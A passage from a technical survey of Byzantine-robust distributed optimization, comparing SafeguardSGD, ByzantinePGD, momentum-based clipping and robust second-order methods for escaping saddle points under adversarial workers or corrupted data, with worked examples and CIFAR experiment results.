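so the safeguard's limit on the total also limits these products. The Gaussian vectors move the parameters too, and the adversary can react to those it has already seen. A separate concentration bound covers this, and it relies on the adversary being unable to predict the next one.

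The argument works only for windows of about $1/\eta$ rounds. Over longer windows the gradient may reverse direction, and an adversary could oppose it before and after the reversal while keeping its own total close to zero. With $T_0\approx1/\eta$, the loss falls whenever $\|g\|^2$ exceeds about $\eta c$, so choosing $\eta\approx\varepsilon^2/c$ brings the gradient norm down to $\varepsilon$. If a small gradient is the only goal, one window is enough, Gaussian noise is unnecessary, and the factor $d$ disappears from the number of rounds.

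### Why the run leaves a saddle

Suppose a long window starts at a point where the loss curves downwards by $\gamma$ along a unit vector $e$. As in the proof for ByzantinePGD, the argument compares two runs, but here both start at the same point. Their Gaussian vectors differ only in the sign of their component along $e$. A Gaussian vector is as likely as its mirror image, so each run on its own is an ordinary run of SafeguardSGD.

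The mirrored noise pushes the runs apart along $e$, and the downward curvature multiplies the gap by $1+\eta\gamma$ per step. If the noise has standard deviation $\nu$ in each direction, the gap after $t$ steps is typically about

$$\nu\sqrt{\eta/\gamma}\,(1+\eta\gamma)^t .$$

Over $1/(\eta\gamma)$ rounds, errors within the safeguard's limits can change the gap by at most about $\sqrt{c\,\eta/\gamma}\,(1+\eta\gamma)^t$. The noise term grows at the same rate, so it outweighs these errors if $\nu^2$ is larger than $c$ by a logarithmic factor. For $c=0.02$, this requires noise with a standard deviation of about 0.14 in each direction, ignoring the logarithmic factor.

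Eventually the gap exceeds $2R$ for a distance $R$ of about $\gamma$, and at least one of the runs must have moved farther than $R$. By symmetry, a single run does so nearly half the time, and the theorem uses a probability of 0.45. Moving that far in $T_1\approx1/(\eta\gamma)$ rounds lowers the loss by about

$$\frac{R^2}{\eta T_1}\approx\gamma^3,$$

which is "improve or localize" again. For $\gamma=\sqrt\varepsilon$ the decrease is $\varepsilon^{3/2}$.

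The dimension enters because $e$ is unknown, so the Gaussian vector has to push equally in all $d$ directions to provide a push along $e$. This can raise the loss by about $\eta^2cd$ per round, or $\eta cd/\gamma$ over a long window. Keeping the increase over a long window below $\gamma^3$ requires $\eta\approx\varepsilon^2/(cd)$, which makes the window about $cd/\varepsilon^{5/2}$ rounds long. The run can contain at most about $(F(w_0)-F^*)/\varepsilon^{3/2}$ windows that lower the loss by $\varepsilon^{3/2}$, and multiplying this count by the window length gives the theorem's $T$.

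### Why two windows

The long window is about $1/\sqrt\varepsilon$ times as long as the short one. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the formulas give $\eta=0.005$, $T_0=200$ and $T_1=2{,}000$ for $\varepsilon=0.01$, $c=0.02$ and a single parameter.

With only the short window, a Byzantine worker could use its whole allowance in the same direction ten times in a row. The total over 2,000 rounds would be $\sqrt{10}$, or about 3.2, times the limit in the escape argument. With only the long window, it could use the allowance for 2,000 rounds within 200 and exceed the limit in the descent argument by the same factor.

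An older algorithm for convex losses, by Alistarh, Allen-Zhu and Li, sums over the entire run, which makes the problem worse. Allen-Zhu and colleagues defeated it on a neural network with four Byzantine workers out of ten. The four behaved honestly most of the time but multiplied their gradients by −5 during five consecutive passes over the data. Over the full run, their total deviation was no larger than an honest worker's, so the algorithm didn't remove them. The attack ruined the model within two passes at every stage of training that Allen-Zhu and colleagues describe.

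### The comparison with ByzantinePGD

Yin and colleagues count rounds and data points. Allen-Zhu and colleagues compare the algorithms by how many gradients of single data points each worker computes. ByzantinePGD takes about $1/\varepsilon^2$ rounds, and in each round a worker computes one gradient for each of the $n$ data points needed to make $\Delta\approx\varepsilon$. The table shows the number of rounds multiplied by $n$, with values for $\alpha=0.1$, $m=100$, $d=100$ and $\varepsilon=0.01$, leaving out constants and logarithms.

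| Method | Gradients per worker | Value | Curvature tolerated |
|---|---|---|---|
| ByzantinePGD, median | $\alpha^2d/\varepsilon^4+d^2/(m\varepsilon^4)+\sqrt d/\varepsilon^3$ | $1.0\times10^{10}$ | 0.4 |
| ByzantinePGD, trimmed mean | $\alpha^2d^2/\varepsilon^4+d^2/(m\varepsilon^4)$ | $2.0\times10^{10}$ | 0.4 |
| ByzantinePGD, filtering | $\alpha/\varepsilon^4+d/(m\varepsilon^4)$ | $1.1\times10^8$ | 0.4 |
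| The same, with smaller $\Delta$ | $\alpha d^2/\varepsilon^5+d^3/(m\varepsilon^5)$ | $1.1\times10^{14}$ | 0.1 |
| SafeguardSGD | $(\alpha^2+1/m)\,d/\varepsilon^4$ | $2.0\times10^8$ | 0.1 |

Allen-Zhu and colleagues call the result for filtering incomparable with theirs. Filtering takes fewer gradients here, but its guarantee allows four times as much downward curvature, and it can handle at most a quarter of the workers being Byzantine. When $\Delta$ is small enough for the curvature guarantees to match, filtering needs about 500,000 times as many gradients as SafeguardSGD.

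SafeguardSGD computes fewer gradients than ByzantinePGD because each worker computes only one per round. But in the matched comparison, it needs $2\times10^8$ rounds of communication, with a fresh random data point per worker in each, while ByzantinePGD with filtering needs about $10^7$ rounds and $1.1\times10^7$ stored data points per worker. If communication is slow or data are scarce, ByzantinePGD could be the better choice even at the stricter tolerance.

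The two analyses also measure noise differently. The bounds for ByzantinePGD allow a spread of about 1 in every direction, so a single gradient in 100 dimensions is typically 10 away from the true one. The theorem for SafeguardSGD limits the length of the whole error vector to 1. SafeguardSGD's number of rounds grows with the square of that limit, so allowing as much noise as ByzantinePGD does would multiply its entry in the table by $d$, to $2\times10^{10}$. That is no better than the trimmed mean and worse than the median, although the curvature guarantee is still stronger. SafeguardSGD would still compute about 5,000 times fewer gradients than filtering with matched guarantees, but it would need over 2,000 times as many rounds.

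### What the theorem assumes

SafeguardSGD removes workers permanently, so an honest worker must never look suspicious by chance. The theorem therefore assumes that the noise is bounded. Karimireddy and colleagues object that this assumption excludes even Gaussian noise and is unlikely to hold in practice. Allen-Zhu and colleagues reply that the result still holds, up to logarithmic factors, if large errors are about as rare as under a Gaussian distribution, which still excludes noise with heavier tails.

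With 100 workers and 1,000 windows, there are 100,000 chances for an honest worker's sum to trigger a false alarm. If the sums have Gaussian tails, a threshold of about six standard deviations makes any false alarm unlikely. If the server knows only the variance, Chebyshev's inequality requires a threshold of about 3,000 standard deviations to keep the risk at 1%, and Byzantine workers could deviate by up to that much without being detected.

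The theorem also assumes that every honest worker's stochastic gradient equals, on average, the gradient of the same loss $F$. If honest workers hold different data, their sums drift apart linearly too, and the server cannot distinguish them from attackers. Even if all the data come from one distribution, the sums drift apart somewhat when each worker keeps reusing its own $n$ data points, because its average gradient is off by a constant amount of order $1/\sqrt n$. Over windows much longer than $n$ rounds, this drift exceeds the random noise. The assumption fits best when all workers can draw from the whole dataset, as they can in many data centres.

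Karimireddy and colleagues also point out that the server removes a worker only after using its latest gradient, so a Byzantine worker can destroy the model by sending one enormous vector. They demonstrated this with random vectors of standard deviation $10^8$. The analysis by Allen-Zhu and colleagues leaves out this case because a further check can discard any message far from the majority, but the server has to apply that check before it takes the step.

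Finally, the same workers must stay Byzantine throughout. If the adversary could take over a different set of machines in every round, knowing which worker sent a gradient would not help, and the impossibility proof of Karimireddy and colleagues would apply to every algorithm. As a partial remedy, Allen-Zhu and colleagues propose a variant that readmits all workers at the start of each long window. Their analysis treats these windows separately, so the guarantee still holds if workers switch between honest and Byzantine only between windows. This also lets a machine that failed temporarily rejoin training.

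Dorfman and colleagues respond that there is no reason to expect changes only at those moments. Since $T_1$ grows like $T^{5/8}$, the server may also have to wait a long time for the next reset. Their own method, DynaBRO, relies on very little history. In each round the server draws a random number $J$, which equals $j$ with probability $2^{-j}$. Each worker computes $2^J$ gradients at the current parameters, and the server robustly combines the workers' averages over the first gradient, over half of the gradients and over all of them. Writing $\hat g^{\,j}$ for the combined estimate from $2^j$ gradients per worker, it steps against

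$$\hat g^{\,0}+2^J\bigl(\hat g^{\,J}-\hat g^{\,J-1}\bigr),$$

and uses only $\hat g^{\,0}$ if $2^J$ is larger than $T$. The factor $2^J$ offsets the probability $2^{-J}$, so on average the differences add up to the most accurate estimate. For $T=10{,}000$, the result has the low bias of a batch of 8,192 but costs only about 13 gradients per round on average. A further test ignores the difference when it is suspiciously large.

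DynaBRO keeps its convergence rate even if workers switch between honest and adversarial in about $\sqrt T$ rounds. However, its theorem guarantees only a small gradient, which does not rule out a saddle point.

### Momentum as a lighter form of memory

Karimireddy and colleagues have the workers keep track of past gradients. Each honest worker sends its momentum instead of its latest gradient. In a run of $T$ rounds, this momentum is a running average over about $\sqrt T$ gradients. Averaging reduces the noise, so a steady Byzantine shift that would be hidden among single gradients can be detected.

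The server combines the averages $x_i$ by centred clipping. It starts from the previous round's result $v$ and computes

$$v+\frac1m\sum_{i=1}^m(x_i-v)\,\min\Bigl(1,\frac{\tau}{\|x_i-v\|}\Bigr),$$

which limits the influence of any one worker to $\tau/m$. No worker is ever excluded, so an honest worker with one extreme gradient suffers no lasting penalty, and the theory needs only a bound $\sigma^2$ on the variance of the noise. The proven error bound for the clipping rule has a constant of 4,000 and covers $\alpha\le0.1$, but Karimireddy and colleagues did not try to optimize either number.

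To bring the root-mean-square gradient norm down to $\varepsilon$, their method needs a number of rounds of order

$$\Bigl(\alpha+\frac1m\Bigr)\frac{\sigma^2}{\varepsilon^4},$$

with other constants left out. The weaker noise assumption replaces $\alpha^2$ by $\alpha$. For $\alpha=0.1$ and $m=100$ the factor is 0.11 instead of 0.02, and the Byzantine term dominates as soon as there is more than one Byzantine worker, rather than more than ten. The difference comes from rare, large honest gradients, which an adversary can imitate, as in the example with $w-7.7$. If the noisy gradients are also Lipschitz on average, a corrected form of momentum reduces the number of rounds to order $\sqrt{\alpha+1/m}\,/\varepsilon^3$.

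Both results concern only the gradient, and Karimireddy and colleagues acknowledge that SafeguardSGD converges to a local minimum while their own method may converge to a saddle point. Later work on momentum also aims only for a small gradient. *Accelerating Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning with Compressed Communication* (Li, Liu and Yi, 2026) applies momentum twice, which removes the need for large batches when workers compress their messages, and reaches a small gradient in about $\varepsilon^{-4}$ rounds. *Byzantine-Robust Optimization under $(L_0, L_1)$-Smoothness* (Bolatov, Horváth and colleagues, 2026) allows losses whose gradients have no single Lipschitz constant. Its error falls like $T^{-1/4}$ to a floor set by the aggregation rule and the differences between workers' data.

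## Does estimating curvature directly help?

At a saddle point the gradient is zero, so even a small false message can change the direction of the gradient estimate. The curvature there need not be small. On the mountain pass, the lowest eigenvalue of the Hessian is −0.1 no matter how close the iterate is to the saddle, so an adversary would need a large error to hide it. Two groups have tried to use this. In *Escaping Saddle Points in Distributed Newton's Method* (Avishek Ghosh and colleagues), each worker computes a step from its own Hessian, and the server averages the steps. *Robust Second-Order Nonconvex Optimization and Its Application to Low Rank Matrix Sensing* (Li, Diakonikolas and colleagues, 2024) instead combines the Hessians robustly.

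### A Newton step from every worker

Newton's method approximates the loss by a quadratic function and moves to the point where the slope of that function is zero. Near a saddle, that point is the saddle itself. On the mountain pass, a Newton step from $w_2=0.05$ goes straight to $w_2=0$. Nesterov and Polyak solved this problem in 2006 by adding a cubic term. In the distributed version, worker $i$ computes the gradient $g_i$ and Hessian $H_i$ of its own loss and finds the step

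$$p_i=\arg\min_p\;\; g_i^\top p+\tfrac12\,p^\top H_i\,p+\tfrac M6\|p\|^3 .$$

The first term lowers the expression for steps against the slope, and the second lowers it for steps along downward curvature. The third, cubic term penalises long steps. Without it, the expression would have no minimum near a saddle, because the quadratic part decreases without bound along the downward direction. If $M$ is at least $\rho$, the whole expression is an upper bound on the change in the worker's loss, so the step that minimises it cannot raise that loss. The minimum has no closed formula, as *Federated Cubic Regularized Newton Learning with Sparsification-amplified Differential Privacy* (2024) notes, so workers have to find it numerically.

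At the saddle, where $g_i=0$, the best step has length $2\lambda/M$ and goes either way along the downward direction. With $\lambda=0.1$ and $M=1$, this length is 0.2. The method therefore leaves a saddle without a random perturbation or the extra rounds that ByzantinePGD uses for escape attempts.

Workers may compress their steps before sending them. The theory allows any compression $Q$ with $\|Q(p)-p\|^2\le(1-\delta)\|p\|^2$, where $\delta=1$ means no compression. Sending only the largest tenth of the coordinates satisfies this with $\delta=0.1$. The server drops the fraction $\beta\ge\alpha$ of messages with the largest norms and moves the parameters by the average of the rest.

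### The stated guarantee

Theorem 4 of Ghosh and colleagues assumes that the loss, its gradient and its Hessian are all Lipschitz, and that every honest worker solves its cubic problem exactly. Honest workers may hold different data, but each one's gradient must be within $\Delta_g$ of $\nabla F$, and its Hessian within $\Delta_H$ of $\nabla^2F$, at every iterate. For $\alpha\le\beta\le1/2$, the theorem states that one of the points visited in $T$ rounds satisfies

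$$\|\nabla F(w)\|\le\frac{\chi_1}{T^{2/3}}+\Delta_g+O\!\left(\frac1T\right),\qquad \lambda_{\min}(\nabla^2F(w))\ge-\frac{\chi_2}{T^{1/3}}-\Delta_H-O\!\left(\frac1T\right).$$

Ignoring constants, reducing the first term to 0.01 takes 1,000 rounds, compared with 10,000 for gradient methods, which have a rate of $T^{-1/2}$. But the constants matter because the theorem sets $M$ proportional to the number of workers $m$, which makes both $\chi_1$ and $\chi_2$ grow like $m$. Going from one worker to 100 multiplies the number of rounds in the gradient bound by 1,000. This dependence looks like an artefact of the proof, since workers with identical data would all send the same step and their average would not depend on $m$.

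The terms $\Delta_g$ and $\Delta_H$ do not shrink with more rounds. When all data come from one distribution, they fall like $1/\sqrt n$ as each worker gets more data. They remain even if every worker is honest, whereas the error floor in Shi and colleagues' bound for first-order methods disappears in that case. Extra smoothness alone does not lower such floors. Malinovsky and colleagues show that a Lipschitz Hessian, combined with an extrapolation step, reduces the errors in Muon that depend on the step size but leaves the Byzantine floor unchanged.

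### Short steps in the wrong direction

According to the theorem, the only lasting errors are $\Delta_g$ and $\Delta_H$, and the damage from Byzantine workers vanishes like $1/T$. A small example contradicts this. Let ten workers hold identical data, so that $\Delta_g=\Delta_H=0$. Four are Byzantine, and the server drops the four longest messages. The six honest workers all send the same step $p$, and each Byzantine worker sends $-p/2$. The server keeps the four Byzantine messages, which are the shortest, and two honest ones. They add up to

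$$2p-4\cdot\tfrac12p=0 .$$

The iterate never moves, no matter how large the gradient is. The same attack works whenever $2\alpha+\beta\ge1$, so the theorem cannot hold for the whole range of $\alpha$ and $\beta$ it covers.

The error in the proof comes from rescaling the workers' messages. In the paper, a worker sends $p_i/\theta$ instead of $p_i$, and the server multiplies the average by a step size $\eta$. The theorem sets both $\eta$ and $\theta$ to $c/T$. The proof treats the length of the longest honest message as a constant, so that its product with $\eta$ vanishes like $1/T$. But dividing by $\theta$ makes the messages grow in proportion to $T$, so the product is the length of the longest honest step, which need not shrink as $T$ grows.

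Trimming works near a saddle when fewer workers are Byzantine and the data is identical across workers. Suppose two of the ten workers are Byzantine, the server drops two messages, and the iterate is at $w_2=0.05$ on the mountain pass. Each honest worker sends a step of 0.24 to the right. The two Byzantine workers do the most damage by sending nearly the same step to the left, but the average is still 0.12 to the right.

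The iterate can get stuck again when the honest workers' data differ. At $w_2=0.05$ the true slope is −0.005. Suppose five of the eight honest workers measure −0.014 and the other three measure 0.01, which average to the true slope. All eight measure the curvature exactly. With $M=1$, the five each send a step of 0.295 to the right, and the three each send a step of 0.273 to the left. The server drops the two longest steps, both to the right. The remaining six honest steps add up to 0.065, so each Byzantine worker sends −0.033 to make the total zero. The iterate doesn't move, so the honest workers send the same steps in the next round, and the same attack works every time. Under the theorem, the curvature bound approaches zero because $\Delta_H=0$, but the iterate stays at a point with curvature −0.1.

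Trimming by length does not help here because the false messages are the shortest. An honest worker near a saddle sends a nearly full-length step even if its gradient only slightly favours one side, so the steps act like votes. If 10% of the workers are Byzantine and the honest gradients are normally distributed with standard deviation $s$, the adversary can tie the vote wherever the true slope is below about $0.14s$. (This ignores trimming and small differences in length.) The adversary can shift the coordinate-wise median of the gradients by the same amount, so knowing the curvature does not make the trap narrower in this case.

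In an extra round of communication, the server could average the workers' gradients and send the result back, so that all workers use the same gradient in their cubic problems. Ghosh and colleagues suggest this only for the case with no Byzantine workers. With Byzantine workers, the server would need a robust average, which has error $\Delta$. In their experiments, their method took at least 25% fewer iterations than ByzantinePGD, but they didn't try any attacks aimed at a saddle.

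### Corrupted data instead of corrupted workers

Li and colleagues study a setting without workers. An adversary inspects all $N$ data points and replaces a fraction $\alpha$ of them with arbitrary points before the algorithm receives them. The algorithm can compute the gradient and Hessian of the loss for each data point.

The two models can differ greatly. If 1% of all data points are corrupted at random and each worker holds 100 of them, about 63% of the workers have at least one bad point. A server that judges whole workers would then face a corrupted majority, although 99% of the data is good. However, a Byzantine worker can change its answers from round to round, which a corrupted data point cannot do. The proof by Li and colleagues would still hold in that case, because it bounds the estimation error at every $w$ using only properties of the good points.

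At each iterate the algorithm estimates the mean gradient with a version of iterative filtering. It does the same for the mean Hessian, treated as a vector with $d^2$ entries. Let $\sigma_g^2$ be the largest variance of the gradient in any direction, and $\sigma_H^2$ the same for the Hessian's $d^2$ entries. With about $d^2/\alpha$ data points, up to logarithms, the algorithm finds with high probability a point where

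$$\|\nabla F(w)\|\le O(\sigma_g\sqrt\alpha)\quad\text{and}\quad\lambda_{\min}(\nabla^2F(w))\ge-O(\sigma_H\sqrt\alpha).$$

Neither bound depends on the dimension, provided that $\sigma_g$ and $\sigma_H$ do not grow with it. A smaller $\alpha$ requires more data points because the target error is smaller. Random error in $d^2$ entries is of order $\sqrt{d^2/N}$, and $N\approx d^2/\alpha$ reduces it to $\sqrt\alpha$. More data does not improve the guarantee further. With 1% of the points corrupted, both errors stay at about a tenth of the corresponding spread.

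The result carries over to Byzantine workers if the server treats each worker's average gradient and Hessian as one data point. Averaging over $n$ points per worker would reduce the errors to order $\sqrt{\alpha/n}$. However, this approach requires $d^2/\alpha$ workers, which is 100,000 for $d=100$ and $\alpha=0.1$.

Li and colleagues criticize ByzantinePGD because its curvature tolerance depends on the dimension. Setting $\Delta\approx\sqrt\alpha$ in its bound $\Delta^{2/5}d^{1/5}$ gives $(\alpha d)^{1/5}$. For $\alpha=0.01$ and $d=100$, the tolerance is 1, which guarantees nothing for a loss with $L=1$. With a million parameters, it is 6.3. The criticism is right for corrupted data, where $\Delta$ cannot shrink. But with Byzantine workers, the tolerance is $(\alpha d/n)^{1/5}$ if there are enough workers, where $n$ is the number of data points on each. For $\alpha=0.01$, $d=100$ and $n=10{,}000$,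 it is 0.16.

### Descending with an inexact gradient and Hessian

The robust estimates are the inputs to an optimizer from *A randomized algorithm for nonconvex minimization with inexact evaluations and complexity guarantees* (Li and Wright, 2023). Li and colleagues analyse a simplified form of it, which works as follows.

1. If the estimated gradient $\hat g$ is longer than $\varepsilon_g$, take the step $w\leftarrow w-\hat g/L$.
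2. Otherwise, find the smallest eigenvalue of the estimated Hessian and its unit eigenvector $v$. If the eigenvalue is below $-\varepsilon_H$, flip a coin and move a distance $2\varepsilon_H/\rho$ along $v$ or $-v$.
3. If neither test calls for a step, stop and return $w$.

If the gradient estimate is off by at most $\varepsilon_g/3$ and the Hessian estimate by at most $2\varepsilon_H/9$, the returned point has gradient norm at most $\tfrac43\varepsilon_g$ and curvature at least $-\tfrac43\varepsilon_H$.

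On the mountain pass with $\varepsilon_H=0.05$ and $\rho=0.1$, the adversary can shift the estimated curvature by only 0.011, so the estimate stays below −0.088 and the algorithm detects the saddle even if the estimated gradient is exactly zero. It then moves $w_2$ from 0.05 to about 1.05 or −0.95. If the quadratic shape extends that far, the loss falls by about 0.055 or 0.045, respectively.

As in Neon, a coin flip can choose the direction because the loss still falls on average. The expected decrease is at least $2\varepsilon_H^3/(9\rho^2)$ per jump, and every gradient step lowers the loss by at least $\varepsilon_g^2/(6L)$. The expected number of iterations is therefore at most

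$$\frac{F(w_0)-F^*}{\min\bigl(\varepsilon_g^2/(6L),\;2\varepsilon_H^3/(9\rho^2)\bigr)} .$$

Like ByzantinePGD, the optimizer needs no loss values.

The general theorem also requires all iterates to stay in a bounded region, because the estimates rely on a limit on the spread of gradients and Hessians. Li and colleagues assume this for the general theorem but prove it directly for their main application. It holds if the gradient pulls the parameters back whenever they get large, and adding a penalty on $\|w\|^2$ to a Lipschitz loss ensures this.

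### Recovering a matrix from corrupted measurements

In matrix sensing, the task is to recover an unknown $k\times k$ matrix $M^*$ of low rank $r$ from measurements $y_i=\langle A_i,M^*\rangle$, each a weighted sum of its entries. The weights $A_i$ are random Gaussian numbers. Li and colleagues take $M^*$ to be of the form $U^*U^{*\top}$ and search for a $k\times r$ matrix $U$ with $UU^\top=M^*$, so there are $d=kr$ parameters. The population loss is

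$$F(U)=\tfrac12\|UU^\top-M^*\|_F^2 ,$$

where $\|\cdot\|_F$ is the square root of the sum of squared entries. For $k=r=1$ and $M^*=1$ this is twice the double well.

Ge and colleagues' guarantee that every local minimum is global and every saddle is strict does not cover corrupted data. The adversary may change both $A_i$ and $y_i$, and Li and colleagues describe an attack at the saddle $U=0$. Every data point, corrupted or not, has zero gradient there, so no filter on the gradients can detect the corruption. The true Hessian's smallest eigenvalue there is −2 times the largest singular value of $M^*$. To hide this negative curvature, the adversary works out $M^*$ from the clean data. It then inserts false pairs in which each $A_i$ is a fresh Gaussian matrix plus a small multiple of $M^*$, chosen so that the average of $y_iA_i$ over all points is close to zero. The Hessian at $U=0$ depends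 only on that average, so plain averaging makes the saddle look flat.

Filtering by length fails against this attack, as it does in the distributed Newton method. For $k=1{,}000$ and $\alpha=0.1$, a Gaussian weight matrix has norm about 1,000. The added multiple of $M^*$ has norm at most about 20 and raises the total by 0.2, less than the natural variation of 0.7. Iterative filtering instead tests for excess variance. In the direction of $M^*$, the false products $y_iA_i$ add about $10\|M^*\|_F^2$, while the variance of honest ones is at most $2\|M^*\|_F^2$. For this test, the server needs enough data to measure variances reliably in $k^2$ dimensions.

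The full algorithm has two phases. The optimizer above first finds an approximate second-order stationary point, which is close to a global minimum because of the known shape of $F$. Gradient descent with robust gradient estimates then starts from this point. The spread of the gradients is proportional to $\|UU^\top-M^*\|_F$, so the estimates become more accurate as the iterate approaches the solution. Their error is always a small fraction of the remaining distance, which shrinks by a constant factor in every step. Without measurement noise, the algorithm therefore recovers $M^*$ to any desired accuracy even though a fraction $\alpha$ of the data remains corrupted. If the noise has standard deviation $\sigma$, up to a certain limit, the error is of order $\kappa\sigma\sqrt\alpha$, where $\kappa$ is the ratio of a known bound on the largest singular value to the smallest non-zero singular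 value.

The fraction $\alpha$ of corrupted data has to be very small. The theorem allows $\alpha$ up to a constant times $1/(\kappa^3r^3)$, and it requires the bound in $\kappa$ to be at least 36 times the largest singular value. Even in the best case, with rank one, $\kappa$ is 36 and $1/\kappa^3$ is about $2\times10^{-5}$.

Many earlier methods assume that only the measurements $y_i$ are corrupted, not the weights. *Preconditioned subgradient method for composite optimization* (2025) still studies this easier version, using a sum of absolute errors as the loss. Li and colleagues note that on the order of $k$ samples are enough for this version, up to logarithmic factors, while their own algorithm uses $k^2r^2/\alpha$.

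### Do efficient algorithms need d² samples?

An algorithm with unlimited computing time could solve the harder version with about $kr/\alpha$ samples, far fewer than $k^2r^2/\alpha$. Li and colleagues give evidence that efficient algorithms cannot do the same. They consider statistical-query algorithms, which choose bounded functions and receive each function's average over the data distribution, with an error of up to $\tau$, instead of individual data points. Averaging about $1/\tau^2$ data points gives this accuracy. Many spectral methods, moment methods and local searches are statistical-query algorithms.

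The theorem covers rank-one matrices, $M^*=uu^\top$, and any $c$ between 0 and 1/2. To find $u$ to within order $\alpha^{1/4}$, a statistical-query algorithm must either make at least about $2^{k^c}/k^{2-4c}$ queries or use queries so accurate that they take about $k^{2-4c}$ samples, up to a factor that depends only on $\alpha$. For small $c$, the number of samples is close to $k^2$, and for any fixed $c$, the number of queries grows faster than any power of $k$.

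The proof hides $u$ among many nearly perpendicular directions. For each direction, the adversary adds false data so that the mean and variance of the weights, given the measurement, look like those of pure noise. Two random unit vectors $v$ and $v'$ in $k$ dimensions have an inner product of about $1/\sqrt k$, so the matrices $vv^\top$ and $v'v'^\top$ have an inner product of about $1/k$. The overlap between the two data distributions involves the square of this, or about $1/k^2$. A query designed for one direction therefore gives almost no information about another unless it is accurate to about $1/k$, which takes $k^2$ samples.

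This does not prove that every fast algorithm needs $k^2$ samples. Gaussian elimination, for example, solves some noiseless problems that are hard for statistical query algorithms. The theorem is also asymptotic. If the unspecified constant in the exponent is 1, the lower bound on the number of queries is below one for $k=10^6$ and $c=0.1$. The hard examples have measurement noise much larger than the signal, so they don't cover exact recovery without noise. They also don't rule out better methods for other losses, or for Byzantine workers that each average over many data points.

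### Paying for the Hessian

Much of the newer work on unreliable Hessians deals with random errors. *Second-order Optimization under Heavy-Tailed Noise* (2025) reports that second-order methods are extremely sensitive to noise, particularly in the Hessian, and clips Hessian estimates to limit the effect of rare large errors. *From Imperfect Information to Controlled Steps* (2026) leaves to future work the problem of finding second-order stationary points when both gradients and Hessians have heavy-tailed noise. A method for this would have to distinguish real negative curvature from estimation error, as a server under attack must also do. *Second-Order Convergence in Private Stochastic Non-Convex Optimization* (2025) seeks second-order guarantees in a different setting, where the goal is to protect the privacy of the training data.

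The table shows what robust Hessian estimation requires for $\alpha=0.1$, leaving out constants and logarithms. A Hessian is symmetric, so it has $d(d+1)/2$ distinct entries, at four bytes each.

| Parameters $d$ | Data points for the gradient, $d/\alpha$ | Data points for the Hessian, $d^2/\alpha$ | Size of one Hessian |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1,000 | 100,000 | 20 kB |
| 10,000 | 100,000 | $10^9$ | 200 MB |
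| 1,000,000 | $10^7$ | $10^{13}$ | 2 TB |

The dimension-free guarantee is practical with 100 parameters, but with a million, each worker would have to send 2 terabytes for every Hessian estimate, compared with 4 megabytes for a gradient. The server needs the Hessian only where the gradient is small, which reduces the number of estimates but not the size of each one. In the distributed Newton method, each worker uses its Hessian locally and sends only $d$ numbers, but the server has no Hessians to compare and so cannot filter out false curvature. Comparing gradients along all $d$ axes also avoids sending Hessians, but it takes $2d$ rounds and about four times as much total communication as sending one Hessian.

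## What do experiments show?

Yin and colleagues introduced the saddle-point attack with a mathematical argument and reported no experiments. Later papers trained models with Byzantine workers, but they mostly report the model's final accuracy or how soon its gradient became small. Neither measurement shows whether the adversary held training at a saddle point.

### Image classifiers with four Byzantine workers out of ten

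In 2020, Allen-Zhu and colleagues trained ResNet-20, a small image-recognition network, on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, which contain photographs in 10 and 100 classes. Four of the ten workers were Byzantine, and each honest worker computed its gradients on batches of ten images. Training lasted 140 epochs (passes over the data). Ordinary stochastic gradient descent using only the six honest workers' gradients reached a test accuracy of 91.7% on CIFAR-10 and 68.0% on CIFAR-100.

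Allen-Zhu and colleagues compared SafeguardSGD with several defences that look only at the current round. In one of these, Zeno, the server uses ten images to estimate how much each worker's gradient would lower the loss, then averages the six best gradients. They tested known attacks and one they designed against their own algorithm, the safeguard attack. In this attack, each Byzantine worker sends its gradient with the sign reversed and the length multiplied by 0.6 or 0.7, which keeps it close to the removal threshold. The table gives accuracy on CIFAR-10 in percent. Krum isn't designed for four Byzantine workers out of ten, so its column gives results for three.

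| Attack | SafeguardSGD | Coordinate-wise median | Geometric median | Krum | Zeno |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variance | 91.8 | 21.4 | 22.0 | 22.4 | 33.4 |
| Sign-flipping | 92.1 | 22.0 | 59.7 | 70.9 | 22.4 |
| Safeguard, 0.6 | 89.3 | 21.4 | 23.1 | 28.7 | 74.5 |
| Safeguard, 0.7 | 92.1 | 21.6 | 20.0 | 24.5 | 33.4 |

In the variance attack, the four Byzantine workers shifted their messages by 0.3 standard deviations, and SafeguardSGD removed all of them within 150 rounds. After 100 rounds, the running sums of any two honest workers were between 5.3 and 6.3 apart, while an honest and a Byzantine sum were at least 12.5 apart. A simple calculation gives nearly the same ratio between these distances. If the noise in each coordinate has standard deviation $s$, two honest sums differ by about $\sqrt{200}\,s\approx14s$ after 100 rounds. A Byzantine sum differs from an honest one by about $31s$,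 mostly because the shifts have added up to $30s$, so the predicted ratio is 2.2.

The safeguard attack did more damage at the lower strength. With a factor of 0.6, SafeguardSGD removed no workers, and its accuracy fell to 89.3% on CIFAR-10 and 60.0% on CIFAR-100. With a factor of 0.7, it caught between one and four attackers in each CIFAR-10 run and lost no accuracy. On CIFAR-100 at 0.7, it caught two attackers in every run and reached 65% accuracy, while a version with a single window caught at most one and stayed at 60%. This gives some practical support for using two windows.

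It is less clear how much the server must know in advance. The main text says that choosing the thresholds requires a trial run on an honest worker, but an appendix says that only the first version needed this run, which lasted 20 epochs. In the later version, the server finds the most central worker and the distance from it within which a majority of the others lie. It then removes any worker farther away than 1.5 times that distance or 1.5 times 5, whichever is larger. The value 5 is based on the size of gradients in this task, so another task might need a different one.

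### How much of the gap is due to the attack?

Plain averaging, with no defence, scored 81.4% under sign-flipping, higher than every defence in the table except SafeguardSGD. Krum and this version of the geometric median each use only one worker's gradient per round, so they lose the benefit of averaging even without an adversary. When the Byzantine workers computed honest gradients on wrongly labelled images, Krum and the geometric median both scored about 83%. SafeguardSGD caught none of the Byzantine workers in that test but still reached 92.4%, above the 91.7% for honest workers alone. Allen-Zhu and colleagues explain that such wrong labels can act as a mild regularizer, which improves accuracy on new images. The table has no attack-free row for the rival defences, so it doesn't show how much of their lost accuracy is due to the attack.

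Plain averaging does well under sign-flipping because the attack only shortens the step. Six workers send the gradient and four send its negative, so the average is, in expectation, $(6-4)/10=0.2$ times the true gradient. For the safeguard attack with factor 0.6, the multiple is $(6-2.4)/10=0.36$ if the server removes nobody. A positive multiple of the true gradient still leads away from a saddle. On the mountain pass, with $\lambda=0.1$ and step size 1, the iterate would take about 85 steps to get from $w_2=0.05$ to 1 at the 0.36 multiple, compared with 31 in an honest run. To keep the iterate near the saddle, the Byzantine workers would have to cancel the slope completely.

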